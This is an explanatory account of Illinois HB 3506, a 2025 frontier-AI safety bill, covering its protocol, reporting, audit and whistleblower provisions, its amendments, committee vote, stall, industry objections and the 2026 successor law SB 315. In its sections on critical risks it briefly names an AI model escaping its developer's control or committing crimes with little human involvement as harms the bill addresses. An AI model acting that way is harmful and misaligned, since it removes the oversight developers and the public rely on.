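# Illinois HB 3506: how a 2025 AI safety bill moved through the House, and how supporters and industry responded

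## What the bill proposed in February 2025

House Bill 3506 (HB 3506), the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, would have regulated the companies that train the most expensive artificial intelligence models. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech filed it in February 2025. It would have required these companies to write and publish a plan for preventing disasters involving their models, report on the risks every 90 days, and hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether they were following the plan. One House committee approved the bill in March 2025, but the full House never voted on it. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement through a different bill, SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, counts it as the first such mandate in any state.

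### The California precedent

Much of what HB 3506 proposed had already appeared in SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that the state's legislature passed in 2024. The governor vetoed it on September 29 of that year, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Didech filed HB 3506 a little over four months later.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, summarizes California's bill in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The summary lists safety and security protocols, detailed risk assessments, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, a new regulatory board and plans for a public computing cluster. HB 3506 included the protocols, risk assessments and audits, but not the other three. Both bills used a $100 million figure, which in SB 1047 was the minimum training cost of the models it applied to, according to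 the law firm Pillsbury. SB 1047 also placed duties on developers before they began training a covered model, according to the official digest carried by CalMatters, whereas nothing in HB 3506 depended on the start of training.

HB 3506 also shares some wording with California's SB 1047. The introduced text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), defines an AI model in terms close to those of an earlier version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarizes. Similar definitions are common in AI law, so this likeness proves little. A better clue is that HB 3506's definition of "employee" refers to "covered models", a term that SB 1047 defined but HB 3506 did not. The term looks like a leftover from the California text or from a draft based on it.

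It is unknown who adapted the text. The bill carries a number from the Legislative Reference Bureau, which drafts bills for Illinois legislators, but the number does not show where the idea originated. No public source names an outside drafter or any group that brought the text to Didech.

### The sponsor and the path through the House

Didech is a Democrat and attorney from Buffalo Grove, in the Chicago suburbs, who has represented the 59th District since January 2019. His Illinois General Assembly member page, *Daniel Didech (D)*, lists him as chief sponsor of dozens of bills in the same two-year session, on subjects including flamethrowers and township websites. He was also vice-chair of the committee that would hear HB 3506. The General Assembly's roster, *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee*, lists eight Democrats and four Republicans.

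A House bill starts with a first reading, at which the clerk reads out only its title, and then goes automatically to the Rules Committee. Under *HR0015*, the Illinois House of Representatives' rules for 2025 and 2026, the Speaker appoints three of that committee's five members and the minority leader appoints the other two. The committee can send the bill to a subject committee, which may amend it and votes on whether to recommend it. A recommended bill goes onto the House calendar for second reading, when the full House can amend it, and then to third reading and a vote on passage. The three readings must be on different days. Passage usually takes 60 of 118 votes, according to the League of Women Voters of Illinois' *How Laws Get Passed in Illinois*, and the bill then goes through the Senate and to the governor. The Speaker sets deadlines for bills, and a bill that misses one normally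 goes back to the Rules Committee under Rule 19(a). This stalls the bill but doesn't defeat it. If a subject committee has already approved the bill, a majority of the Rules Committee can return it to its old place on the calendar. A bill that loses its vote on third reading is dead unless the House reconsiders.

Didech filed HB 3506 with the clerk on February 7, 2025. It had its first reading on February 18 and went to the Rules Committee the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *HB3506* (2025).

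### The stated reasons

The bill opened with five legislative findings as its official rationale. The first is that AI could advance medicine, climate science and education, and help the Illinois economy. The next two are that, without proper human control, future AI could help people create and spread biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or tools for cyberattacks, and that future models might cause serious harm with little human involvement. A fourth is that the state has an "essential role" in promoting transparency, security and reasonable care among developers of the most powerful systems.

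The bill's findings made a precautionary case for it, based on claims about the future hedged with "may" and "potential". They cited no incident or study and included no claim that any model then on the market was dangerous.

The fifth finding is a little surprising in a safety bill. It praises developers for lowering the price of access to models, helping safety researchers, making models from different companies work together, helping small businesses use them, and keeping what users type private. Its likely purpose is clear only from the passage on lawsuits near the end of the bill.

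### Who and what the bill covered

The bill defined a "developer" as any person, including a company, that had trained at least one foundation model using computing power worth at least $100 million. It defined a foundation model as an AI model that learns from a broad data set, applies across a wide range of contexts, and uses self-supervision in training. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, rather than from labels that people have added.

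The bill measured the $100 million by the market price of cloud computing, so a company with its own data centers could not fall below the threshold by citing lower internal costs. Salaries, data and research did not count towards the total. The definition had no revenue test and did not require a company to have an office in Illinois.

A company with even one expensive model fell under the bill, and its duties then covered its foundation models in general, including cheaper ones. The company could exclude models that posed only limited critical risks if its protocol described how it did so.

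"Critical risk" is the term on which nearly everything else depends. It meant a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that the development, storage or deployment of a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to money or property. The harm also had to come about in one of four ways:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
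- a cyberattack;
- conduct by the model, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The bill would therefore almost never have covered biased hiring software, deepfakes or faulty medical advice, even when they caused harm. Nor would it have covered most misuse that a person could have carried out without the model. Harm caused by an intervening person would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely".

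In the bill, "deploy" covered any use of a model except use reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models. On a plain reading, a company that used an unreleased model in its own accounts department would have deployed it.

### A protocol that developers write themselves

The central duty was to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol. The bill listed 13 things the protocol had to describe in detail, but mostly did not dictate what the descriptions should contain.

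Three of the items were the basis for the rest. The developer would have had to explain how it would manage critical risks, how it excluded any low-risk models, and what thresholds would make a critical risk intolerable. It would also have had to justify those thresholds and state what it would do if a model crossed one. The bill set no thresholds, so a company could have chosen permissive ones if it publicly justified them.

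Another three covered testing and release. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical risks and how they accounted for someone misusing a model, modifying it or using it to build another one. It had to give the procedure for deciding whether and how to deploy a model that posed critical risks. It also had to explain how the developer decided whether to test again after changing a model, widening access to it or combining it with other software, since a model that was harmless as a chatbot may be less safe once it can run programs.

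Three more topics were security against unauthorized access to a model by insiders or outsiders; the safeguards that reduced critical risks, including how well they worked and where they fell short; and the response if a disaster happened or was imminent.

The last four dealt with openness to outsiders: when the developer would report incidents and to whom, when it could change the protocol, which parts were detailed enough for independent experts to assess the science, and what other role third parties with no financial interest played. Several required very little. A developer with no outside experts could apparently have complied by stating that it had none. The developer could also choose its own conditions for reporting incidents, whereas SB 1047 had set a 72-hour deadline.

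Developers would have written their own protocols and been legally required to follow them. The bill required no licence or state approval before a company trained or released a model, and it named no agency to review the protocols. A developer could have changed its protocol before telling the public, since it had 30 days after a material change took effect to publish that change.

Under that design, a careful company with a demanding protocol would run more legal risk than a careless one with a vague protocol, because it would have made more promises it could break. The audit and the passage on reasonable care partly addressed this weakness, but neither gave the state power to reject a poor protocol.

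### Reports, audits and redactions

The bill would have required a developer to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days. Each report would have covered the period from 120 days to 30 days before its submission, so a report submitted on July 1 would have covered March 3 to June 1. The delay would have given companies a month to write the report, and the public would have received the official explanation of a risky new model one to four months after its release.

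Each report had to give the conclusions of any risk assessments from the period. If the developer had deployed a model that would, without safeguards, be riskier than anything it had deployed before, the report had to explain how and why the developer decided to deploy it and what protections it put in place. For each type of critical risk, the developer also had to assess the relevant capabilities of whichever of its models would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not", unless nothing had changed since the previous period. This was probably the most intrusive reporting requirement, since outsiders would have learned something about unreleased models. The developer also had to keep records of its tests and results for five years, in enough detail for a qualified third party to repeat the tests.

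The bill required a developer to have a "reputable third-party auditor" conduct a yearly audit. The developer had to give the auditor access to all the materials it had produced under the act and anything else the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor would report on whether the developer had followed its protocol, any passages of the protocol too unclear to determine compliance, and any signs that the developer had knowingly made false or misleading statements or had improperly redacted documents. The developer then had to publish the report within 90 days of its completion.

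The second of those tasks was the bill's main safeguard against vague protocols, because a company that wrote a vague one would have had to publish an auditor's finding that it was vague. But the auditor's job did not include judging whether the protocol was any good or the models were safe. The text also left "reputable" undefined, set no professional standard for auditors, and had the developer choose and hire its own.

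Under the bill, developers could redact what they published where this was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They had to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed. They also had to keep the full version for at least five years and show it on request to the Illinois Attorney General, the only public official with a clear right to read it.

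### Whistleblowers, penalties and lawsuits

The bill extended the state's existing Whistleblower Act, minus its criminal penalties, to employees who went to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial critical risk. "Employee" included corporate officers, and also contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Inside the company there had to be an anonymous channel for concerns. The person who raised one would get monthly updates, directors and officers without a conflict of interest would see the disclosures and responses every quarter, and the company would keep the records for seven years. (An amendment in March 2025 expanded these protections and renamed the covered companies "large developers".)

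The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaches of the protocol, reporting or audit duties. In setting the amount, a court had to consider how severe the violation was and whether it had led, or could have led, to a critical risk materializing. The text does not make clear whether the cap applied to each violation or to the whole case. Either way, the sum is small for the companies in question, at 1% of the computing bill for the cheapest model that would have brought a developer under the act. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an order to stop any violation, or to stop activities that posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. The power to seek an order against such activities was the closest the bill came to letting the state block a model.

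Developers' larger financial exposure may have come from ordinary negligence suits, in which an injured person argues that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That duty already exists in common law, and HB 3506 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had breached it with respect to critical risks: the quality of the developer's protocol and how closely it had followed it; how its handling of critical risks compared with that of other developers of similar models; how responsibly it had informed the public; and whether the benefit to society of its actions outweighed the risk. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would not have guaranteed that a developer avoided liability.

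The fifth finding seems relevant to the fourth consideration. It lists cheaper access, safety research, interoperability, help for small businesses and user privacy as "important societal benefits", which a developer could have cited in court. The first two considerations would instead have let a plaintiff argue that a protocol was poor in itself, or worse than a competitor's, even if the company had followed it exactly and the auditor had found nothing wrong.

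## From committee approval to a missed deadline, March and April 2025

After its first reading on February 18, HB 3506 spent three weeks in the Rules Committee. On March 11 it went to the House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, and IT Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025), and the committee scheduled a hearing for March 20. House committees had to approve House bills by the next day, Friday, March 21, which Schwarm (2025), in *General Assembly Meets First Deadline*, called the session's first significant deadline.

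Didech filed Committee Amendment 1, which replaced the whole bill, on March 18, and the Rules Committee forwarded it on March 19. Anyone who wanted to comment on the version the committee would vote on had about two days to read its 18 pages.

### The committee vote on March 20

The committee recommended the amended bill by seven votes to four, with one member not voting. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) gives the names, and the split followed party lines:

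- **Yes (seven Democrats):** Anthony DeLuca, Daniel Didech, Kimberly Du Buclet, Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, Edgar González Jr., Rita Mayfield and Abdelnasser Rashid.
- **No (four Republicans):** David Friess, Norine Hammond, Paul Jacobs and Jeff Keicher.
- **Not voting (one Democrat):** Jaime Andrade Jr.

HB 3506 received exactly the seven votes it needed. Under Illinois House rules, a committee can recommend a bill only with the support of a majority of all its appointed members, not just of those voting, and this committee had 12 members. If one more Democrat had withheld support, the motion would have failed, and Didech would have had to seek a second vote with the deadline a day away.

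Andrade's reason for not voting is unknown. He was probably at part of the hearing, because the committee approved two other bills 12-0 that day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee Hearing Details* (2025). One of them, HB 3646, concerned the state's task force on generative AI.

Official pages differ on how the committee adopted the amendment. The status page lists a 7-4 vote, while the hearing page lists a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "nay" without a count. The surviving roll-call sheet covers only the motion to recommend the bill, so the status page may repeat that tally. The difference has no legal consequence, but if it was a voice vote, nobody can tell whether any of the Republicans preferred the amended text while still opposing the bill. The vote records don't include members' reasons, but House rules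 require the Clerk to keep an audio recording of committee proceedings, so their arguments may survive there.

### Who the amended bill covered

Committee Amendment 1, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), kept the bill's basic design: a published protocol, reports every 90 days, a yearly audit and a penalty of up to $1 million. It changed the test for which companies the bill covered and renamed them "large developers".

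Under the original bill, a single model trained with $100 million of computing power was enough, whenever the company had trained it. The amendment set two conditions, and a company had to meet both:

- it had developed a foundation model using computing power worth at least $5 million, at cloud prices when training began;
- within the previous 12 months, it had developed one or more foundation models using computing power worth at least $100 million in total.

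A company might have trained one model two years ago with $120 million of computing power and trained nothing since. The original bill would have covered that company, but the amended bill would not, because the company's total for the past 12 months is zero.

Suppose another company has trained twenty models this year at $6 million each. None of them cost close to $100 million, so the original bill would not have applied. Under the amendment, the company is a large developer because each model cost more than the $5 million minimum and together they cost $120 million.

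The new test was better at catching a company that spread its spending over many mid-sized models. The $5 million minimum would still have excluded a company that spent $100 million on 200 models at $500,000 each, which is sensible if small models pose little critical risk. The 12-month window is harder to defend, because a company that stopped training for a year would no longer have been covered by the act, even if millions of people were still using its most dangerous model.

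The amendment also dropped the requirement for self-supervised training from the definition of a foundation model. Under the new definition, a model only had to be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a developer could not have avoided the law by training its models without self-supervision.

### Critical risks and auditors

The original bill required a critical risk to be "foreseeable and non-trivial", and the amendment changed this to "foreseeable and material". Neither version defined its adjective, but "material" is probably the higher bar. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill more than 100 people, a developer could hardly call that risk trivial but might argue that it was not material. The bill was mostly about very unlikely disasters, so the choice of word could have decided whether a company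 had to deal with such a risk at all.

The amendment also cut the types of harm from four to three by removing a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Instead, the passage on testing required the protocol to describe how the developer's tests accounted for possible escape. Many disasters involving an escaped model would still have fallen under the remaining types, for example if the model carried out a cyberattack. But those types would not have covered a disaster that an escaped model caused by accident, without any weapon, cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

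The amendment partly made up for the lack of a definition of "reputable" in the audit requirement. It required the auditor to employ or contract with at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. The developer would still choose and hire the auditor.

Two smaller edits changed the 90-day risk assessment report to a "transparency report" and removed the stray reference to "covered models" from the definition of "employee".

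### Stronger protection for whistleblowers

The amendment's longest additions concerned employees who reported dangers. The original bill had relied on the state's existing Whistleblower Act and on reports to the Attorney General. The amendment added separate rules for any large developer with at least one employee in Illinois.

Such a company could not retaliate against an employee for giving a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member information about a critical risk. The employee needed only a good-faith belief that the risk existed. This is an easier standard than the original bill's "reasonable cause", because an honest mistake can meet it even if the evidence was weak. Retaliation included threats, interference with future employment, and reporting the immigration status of an employee or family member to the authorities. On a literal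 reading, these rules would have protected the company's employees in other states too, because only the company needed a presence in Illinois.

The amendment also banned company policies that stopped employees from taking concerns to the government, but kept the "reasonable cause" standard for this ban. According to the official synopsis, the ban also covered policies against raising concerns with supervisors and directors, but the amendment's text has no such clause. For internal complaints, the amendment prohibited retaliation and required an anonymous channel.

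An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement at the same seniority, back pay with 9% interest, future lost pay and legal costs. The court could add up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, and had to add a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee. The Attorney General could investigate with subpoenas and sworn questioning, seek the same remedies on employees' behalf, and ask for up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. These fixed sums are tiny for a company that spends $100 million a year on computing. Reinstatement, lost pay and questioning under oath would have mattered more.

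A company could defend itself by showing that it had acted solely for other reasons. The amendment also did not protect disclosures that would breach attorney-client privilege.

### Second reading without a debate

The amended bill went onto the House calendar on the day of the committee vote and had its second reading, a formality, on March 26. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2025) for that day shows that members adjourned until April 7 and left the Clerk to hold a perfunctory session, a sitting for routine business. The Clerk then read out the titles of hundreds of bills, all of which would stay on second reading. HB 3506 was read as "a Bill for an Act concerning business", without discussion.

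Holding a bill at this stage is common and keeps it open to amendment. But HB 3506 still had to advance to third reading and win a vote on passage, and the House would have only one week for both steps after it came back.

### The floor amendment

On April 8, Didech filed Floor Amendment 2, another complete replacement for the bill, and the Rules Committee sent it to the Cybersecurity Committee the same day. This second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) kept the tests for large developers and critical risks and mainly changed how much the public would learn.

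Transparency reports would have been due at least every 180 days, half as often as before. Each would have covered the period from 240 to 60 days before it was submitted, so a July 1 report would have covered November 3 to May 2. The public would have received the official explanation for a risky new model two to eight months after its release, rather than the one to four months under the earlier versions.

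The larger change was that the developer would no longer have had to publish the auditor's report. It would have kept the report for five years and shown it to the Attorney General on request. This weakened the bill's main safeguard against vague protocols, because an auditor's finding that a protocol was too unclear to check could have stayed in the company's files unless the Attorney General asked for it. The drafting was also not quite finished, because the section on redactions still let auditors black out parts of a report that the developer no longer had to publish.

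Developers also gained a new ground for redacting documents, the privacy of customers or employees.

The amendment narrowed the definition of "employee" to "any individual permitted to work by a large developer" and removed the sentence that had expressly included corporate officers, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Officers probably still counted, but contractors and advisers probably did not, because the amendment dealt with them in a new clause. It barred large developers from signing contracts that would prevent those who worked on critical risks from taking well-founded concerns to the government. Contractors and advisers would apparently have lost the anonymous channel and the right to sue over retaliation. This mattered because the industry uses outside experts to test its models.

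The final pages matched the committee version, including the $1 million cap, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders, the four considerations for negligence suits and the remedies for employees.

The changes mostly favored developers and look like concessions. Such concessions would have been normal practice. On March 26 one sponsor told the House that a floor amendment to another bill "brings everybody to neutral", meaning that opponents had dropped their objections. But the text of the HB 3506 amendment and the bill's status page do not show who asked for the changes or whether they satisfied anyone.

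Floor Amendment 2 never came to a vote. The Illinois House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) for April 8 lists dozens of committee reports on floor amendments, but none on this one, and the status page shows no action on it over the next two days. The committee could have taken it up at any time that week on one hour's notice.

### What happened on April 11

The Illinois House of Representatives' *2025 Spring Session Calendar* set an April deadline for third readings of House bills. The Illinois Chamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, gave the date as Friday, April 11. House bills had to pass the House by the end of that day.

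HB 3506 missed the deadline, so it went back to the Rules Committee under Rule 19(a). This happens automatically unless the Speaker moves the deadline or the Rules Committee grants a written exception. Floor Amendment 2 went back with it under Rule 19(c), which covers amendments still pending on a late bill. The House did not vote the bill down on the floor, and the re-referral did not require anyone to decide that it should fail.

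The Illinois House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) for April 11 records that Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch extended the deadline to May 31 for more than 1,000 bills, but HB 3506 was not among them. Its omission probably had little to do with its merits, since the list consists of long runs of consecutive bill numbers and stops at House Bill 2329.

The official record does not show why Didech's bill never reached a vote. He may have lacked the 60 votes for passage. He may have wanted the House to adopt Floor Amendment 2 first, or House leaders may have preferred to spend the time on other bills. More than one of these explanations may be true.

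A shortage of time does not explain the missed deadline very well. The two chambers passed more than 500 bills that week, according to a later bulletin from the Illinois Chamber (2025). But on April 11, with Didech present, the House took up several bills that had been waiting on second reading since March 26, moved them to third reading and passed them the same day. One of these was HB 3646, the task force bill from the same committee hearing, which passed 111-0. The Rules Committee also sent three floor amendments straight to the House that day, so even a late rewrite could get through.

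The House was willing to vote on AI bills. Besides the task force bill, the Chamber's bulletin lists one on AI in health insurance, which passed 79-35, and one barring community colleges from using AI in place of a course's main instructor, which passed 87-17. Two environmental bills on the list passed with 40 votes against them, so Republican opposition like that seen in committee would probably not have been enough to defeat HB 3506 on the floor. If Didech was short of votes, it was probably because some Democrats did not support the bill.

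A majority vote of the Rules Committee could still have returned the bill to second reading. Didech could also have forced it out of the committee with a motion signed by three-fifths of the members of each party's caucus, but every signer had to be a sponsor of the bill, and he was its only sponsor until January 2026. A more common route was to put the language into another bill. A week after the deadline, the Illinois Association of School Boards (IASB, 2025) described this as a way for stalled proposals to survive.

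## Support, opposition and press coverage in 2025

MLex, a news service on regulation, reported on the March 20 hearing the same evening. Miller (2025) wrote in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor* that, after Didech agreed to keep working on amendments, the Cybersecurity Committee approved HB 3506 despite opposition from the technology industry and other business groups.

Nineteen days later, Didech filed Floor Amendment 2, probably to keep that agreement. The agreement may also have secured the committee's approval. The bill had no votes to spare, and a Democrat with doubts about the text could have voted for it expecting it to change. It is unclear to whom Didech made the promise or which changes he had in mind.

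The report also makes it more plausible that the bill missed the deadline because its sponsor was waiting to replace the text before calling a final vote. He had told a committee that the text was unfinished, and the replacement never got out of committee.

### Who took a position

Before an Illinois hearing, people and groups can register support or opposition by submitting a witness slip, a form open to anyone, with or without an account on the legislature's website. The Illinois General Assembly's page for the March 20 hearing links to the slips, but no article or report from 2025 seems to have listed the names on them. Even a full list would need careful reading, because the committee posted the hearing on March 13, five days before Didech filed the amendment that replaced the whole bill. The earliest slips would have been about a text that the committee never voted on.

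No AI safety group, researcher or company is publicly known to have supported HB 3506 in 2025. The Secure AI Project spoke in favor of AI safety rules in Illinois in 2026, but about a different bill, SB 315, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026). Didech is not known to have argued for his bill in any speech, press release or interview in 2025, so the best evidence of his reasons is the bill's list of findings.

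Records of support inside the House are also limited. Seven Democrats voted for the bill in committee, but the Illinois General Assembly's status page listed Didech as its only sponsor that year. By comparison, more than 20 House Democrats sponsored a bill to require human review when state agencies use algorithms for important decisions, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Have Mixed Results Regulating AI*, a Chicago Tribune article that GovTech republished in July 2025. That bill also stalled, so more sponsors would not necessarily have kept HB 3506 from stalling.

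The same article comes closest to explaining the Republican votes against the bill. Jeff Keicher, the committee's Republican spokesperson, agreed that the state should deal with AI that endangers people. But he compared holding back AI development to restricting what people can use metal for, and warned that China and Russia would innovate without such limits. He was talking about AI regulation in general and did not mention HB 3506. He did back another AI bill, which barred chatbots from posing as therapists. His worry about foreign competition would apply most directly to the development of the most powerful models, which HB 3506 targeted.

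### The Illinois Chamber's objections

The Illinois Chamber of Commerce seems to be the only opponent that published its reasons. In its report on the 2025 session, the Chamber marked HB 3506 "Opposed", called it "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective", and wrote that the bill would raise many concerns about trade secrets. The Chamber did not explain either objection or point to a particular provision.

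The Chamber described the bill as a set of standards for public risk assessments and outside audits of AI systems, which makes it sound more prescriptive than it was. Developers would have written their own standards, and the auditor would only have checked whether they followed them. The Chamber may also have used the original text, because Didech's March amendment had renamed the risk assessment reports "transparency reports".

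The compliance objection is weak as a complaint on behalf of Illinois businesses in general. The bill covered only companies that spent at least $100 million on computing to train models, and a business that only used AI had no duties under it. Some of the required paperwork already existed. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that leading AI companies published some of their policies on risk and safety testing, although voluntarily and inconsistently.

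The few companies the bill covered had more reason to object. As introduced, it would have required them to publish at least four risk assessment reports and an audit in a full year, keep records, and maintain an internal channel for employees' concerns. It also made these duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so complying with a similar law in another state apparently would not have been enough.

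The original bill required the auditor to list instances of "ambiguous compliance" as well as clear violations of the protocol, and required the developer to publish the list. A developer would therefore have had to disclose borderline cases even if it had not clearly violated the protocol. Committee Amendment 1 removed the reference to "ambiguous compliance" before the committee voted.

The Chamber did not mention that the bill addressed concerns about trade secrets by letting developers redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect them. The March amendment extended this protection to the auditor's trade secrets.

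But even a redacted report could have given competitors a hint about a company's unreleased models. If a company had an unreleased model that was much better at cyberattacks than anything it had on the market, its next report would have had to assess that capability. The company could have redacted the details, but the bill required a new assessment only if something had changed since the previous period, so competitors could have inferred a change from the assessment's presence.

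The auditor could also have leaked information. It would have had access to anything reasonably necessary for its work, and the original bill did not require it to keep what it saw confidential. A developer could have added that requirement to the auditor's contract.

Floor Amendment 2 would have eased both objections. Less frequent reports would have reduced compliance work, and an unpublished audit would have exposed fewer secrets. However, the amendment kept the yearly audit, the auditor's broad access and the assessments of unreleased models, so it would have done little for a company that mainly feared revealing its next product.

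No source shows that the Chamber asked for any of these concessions. Its report came out after the amendment and still listed the Chamber as opposed. The Chamber may have found the concessions too small, or it may have seen no reason to reconsider a bill that was not advancing.

The Illinois Chamber did not specifically take credit for stopping HB 3506. Its entry on the bill is three sentences long and mentions no lobbying. By contrast, it credited its own efforts with keeping HB 3574, a bill on where Illinois stores state data, from moving forward, and it described two meetings with the Senate president and an amendment it had drafted. In the introduction to its technology chapter, the Chamber claimed more generally that several measures had stalled once their effects were better understood. HB 3506 may have been one of them.

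In that introduction, the Chamber also cautioned members that the stalled technology bills might return with amendments to address critics' concerns, and said it expected more talks with sponsors. It was referring to technology bills as a group and made no prediction about Didech's.

A bill could stall that year without opposition. The AI task force bill had the Chamber's support and passed the House easily, but it never came up for a vote in the Senate. The Chamber thought the Senate was taking a "more deliberative approach" to AI than the House, so HB 3506 could easily have died there even if it had passed the House in April. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), only about 9% of the AI bills it tracked nationally became law. Most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment, so a bill that put direct duties on AI companies had poor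 odds from the start.

### What industry groups argued in other states

The national technology groups left a fuller record of their arguments that spring in New York, where Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. On May 12, 2025, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, R Street and others sent legislative leaders a letter opposing the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). One of their main objections was to what they called a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", which would require developers to act against possible harms before releasing a model.

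The letter was about New York's bill, and the groups sent it a month after HB 3506 had stalled. It is not evidence that any of them opposed the Illinois bill.

Their argument would also have been weaker against HB 3506. The RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while HB 3506 let developers decide whether to deploy such a model unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene.

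As introduced, New York's RAISE Act proposed much larger fines than HB 3506. It would have allowed penalties of up to 5% of a developer's total computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025). A company that had spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation, compared with the $1 million cap in HB 3506.

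A later complaint about California's SB 53 is closer to what the Illinois Chamber wrote. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) that the California bill was "untethered to measurable standards" and that its vague reporting rules would add to companies' burdens. A critic could have made the same point about HB 3506, which let each developer decide what level of risk was intolerable and left it to guess whether a court would find its protocol good enough. But Lekas also called the California bill overly prescriptive, and it is hard to fix both faults at once, because measurable standards would have given companies more certainty by giving them less freedom.

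### How much attention the bill received

The online collection AGORA copied the text of HB 3506 on February 19, 2025, the day after the bill's first reading, so specialists could find it early on. Its inclusion there doesn't show that it was noticed, and the bill is missing from several places where one might expect to see it.

In March 2025, MultiState, which was tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states, presented New York's RAISE Act as the first major AI safety bill of the year. HB 3506 had been on file for at least three weeks by then and shared the RAISE Act's main elements: a published safety protocol, outside audits and whistleblower protections. MultiState's update did not mention Illinois. MultiState may have overlooked HB 3506, or it may have known about the bill and not considered it major. That judgment would have been defensible if the bill was still in the Rules Committee without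 a hearing.

The bill's absence from the Chicago Tribune's July review is more telling, because the review covered AI bills in Illinois, including several that had failed. It discussed measures on insurance, political deepfakes, therapy and community colleges, but did not mention HB 3506 or Didech. Those subjects are easier to explain to newspaper readers than a protocol for preventing disasters that had not happened. Stateline's September article on catastrophic-risk bills also left out Illinois, which is less surprising because it focused on two states where such bills were close to becoming law.

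In their survey of July 10, 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer also left out HB 3506, naming bills from California, New York and Michigan as the three most significant recent state bills on advanced AI. They may have passed over HB 3506 because it had been stuck for three months. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Michigan bill had only been introduced in late June and HB 3506 had already won a committee vote.

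The Michigan bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act, looks a lot like the amended HB 3506. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training AI models and at least $5 million on a single model. It required an anonymous channel for employees and a yearly outside audit of whether the developer was following its protocol. It was the only one of the three bills with an audit requirement, as New York's RAISE Act no longer had one when the legislature passed it in June. Didech had filed his version of the two spending thresholds in March, about three months before the Michigan bill appeared. The two texts may have a common source, but no public record shows one. The Michigan bill's sponsor, Sarah Lightner, was a Republican, whereas all four Republicans on the Illinois committee had voted against HB 3506.

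## The idea returns and becomes law, 2026

A second sponsor joined HB 3506 on January 21, 2026, nine months after it stalled, but this did not bring the bill closer to a vote. Eight days later, Didech filed HB 4705, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, which would have covered large chatbot providers as well as developers of the most advanced models. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) lists a published plan for public safety and child protection, incident reports to the Attorney General, whistleblower protections, third-party audits of large developers, and civil penalties.

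HB 4705 had more sponsors than HB 3506 but did not advance as far. Kimberly Du Buclet and Rita Mayfield, who had both voted for HB 3506 in committee, became sponsors in February. The bill went to a judiciary committee on March 4, missed the committee deadline and returned to the Rules Committee on March 27. It had been there for six weeks when ten more members became sponsors on May 8.

### A Senate bill moves instead

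The bill that became law came from the Senate. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had introduced an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act earlier in the year, but it stalled in May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). On May 13 she announced a bill with the same title, SB 315. It had begun as an unrelated bill in January 2025, and the Senate replaced the entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology policy.

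The stated models for the new text were two laws enacted in late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Didech, who carried SB 315 in the House, said the bill was nearly the same as those laws, The Center Square reported.

The Senate passed SB 315 52-5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110-0 on May 27, as Schweikert reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). All five senators who voted no were Republicans. None of the four House Republicans who had opposed HB 3506 in committee voted against SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on July 6, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), though some accounts give July 7.

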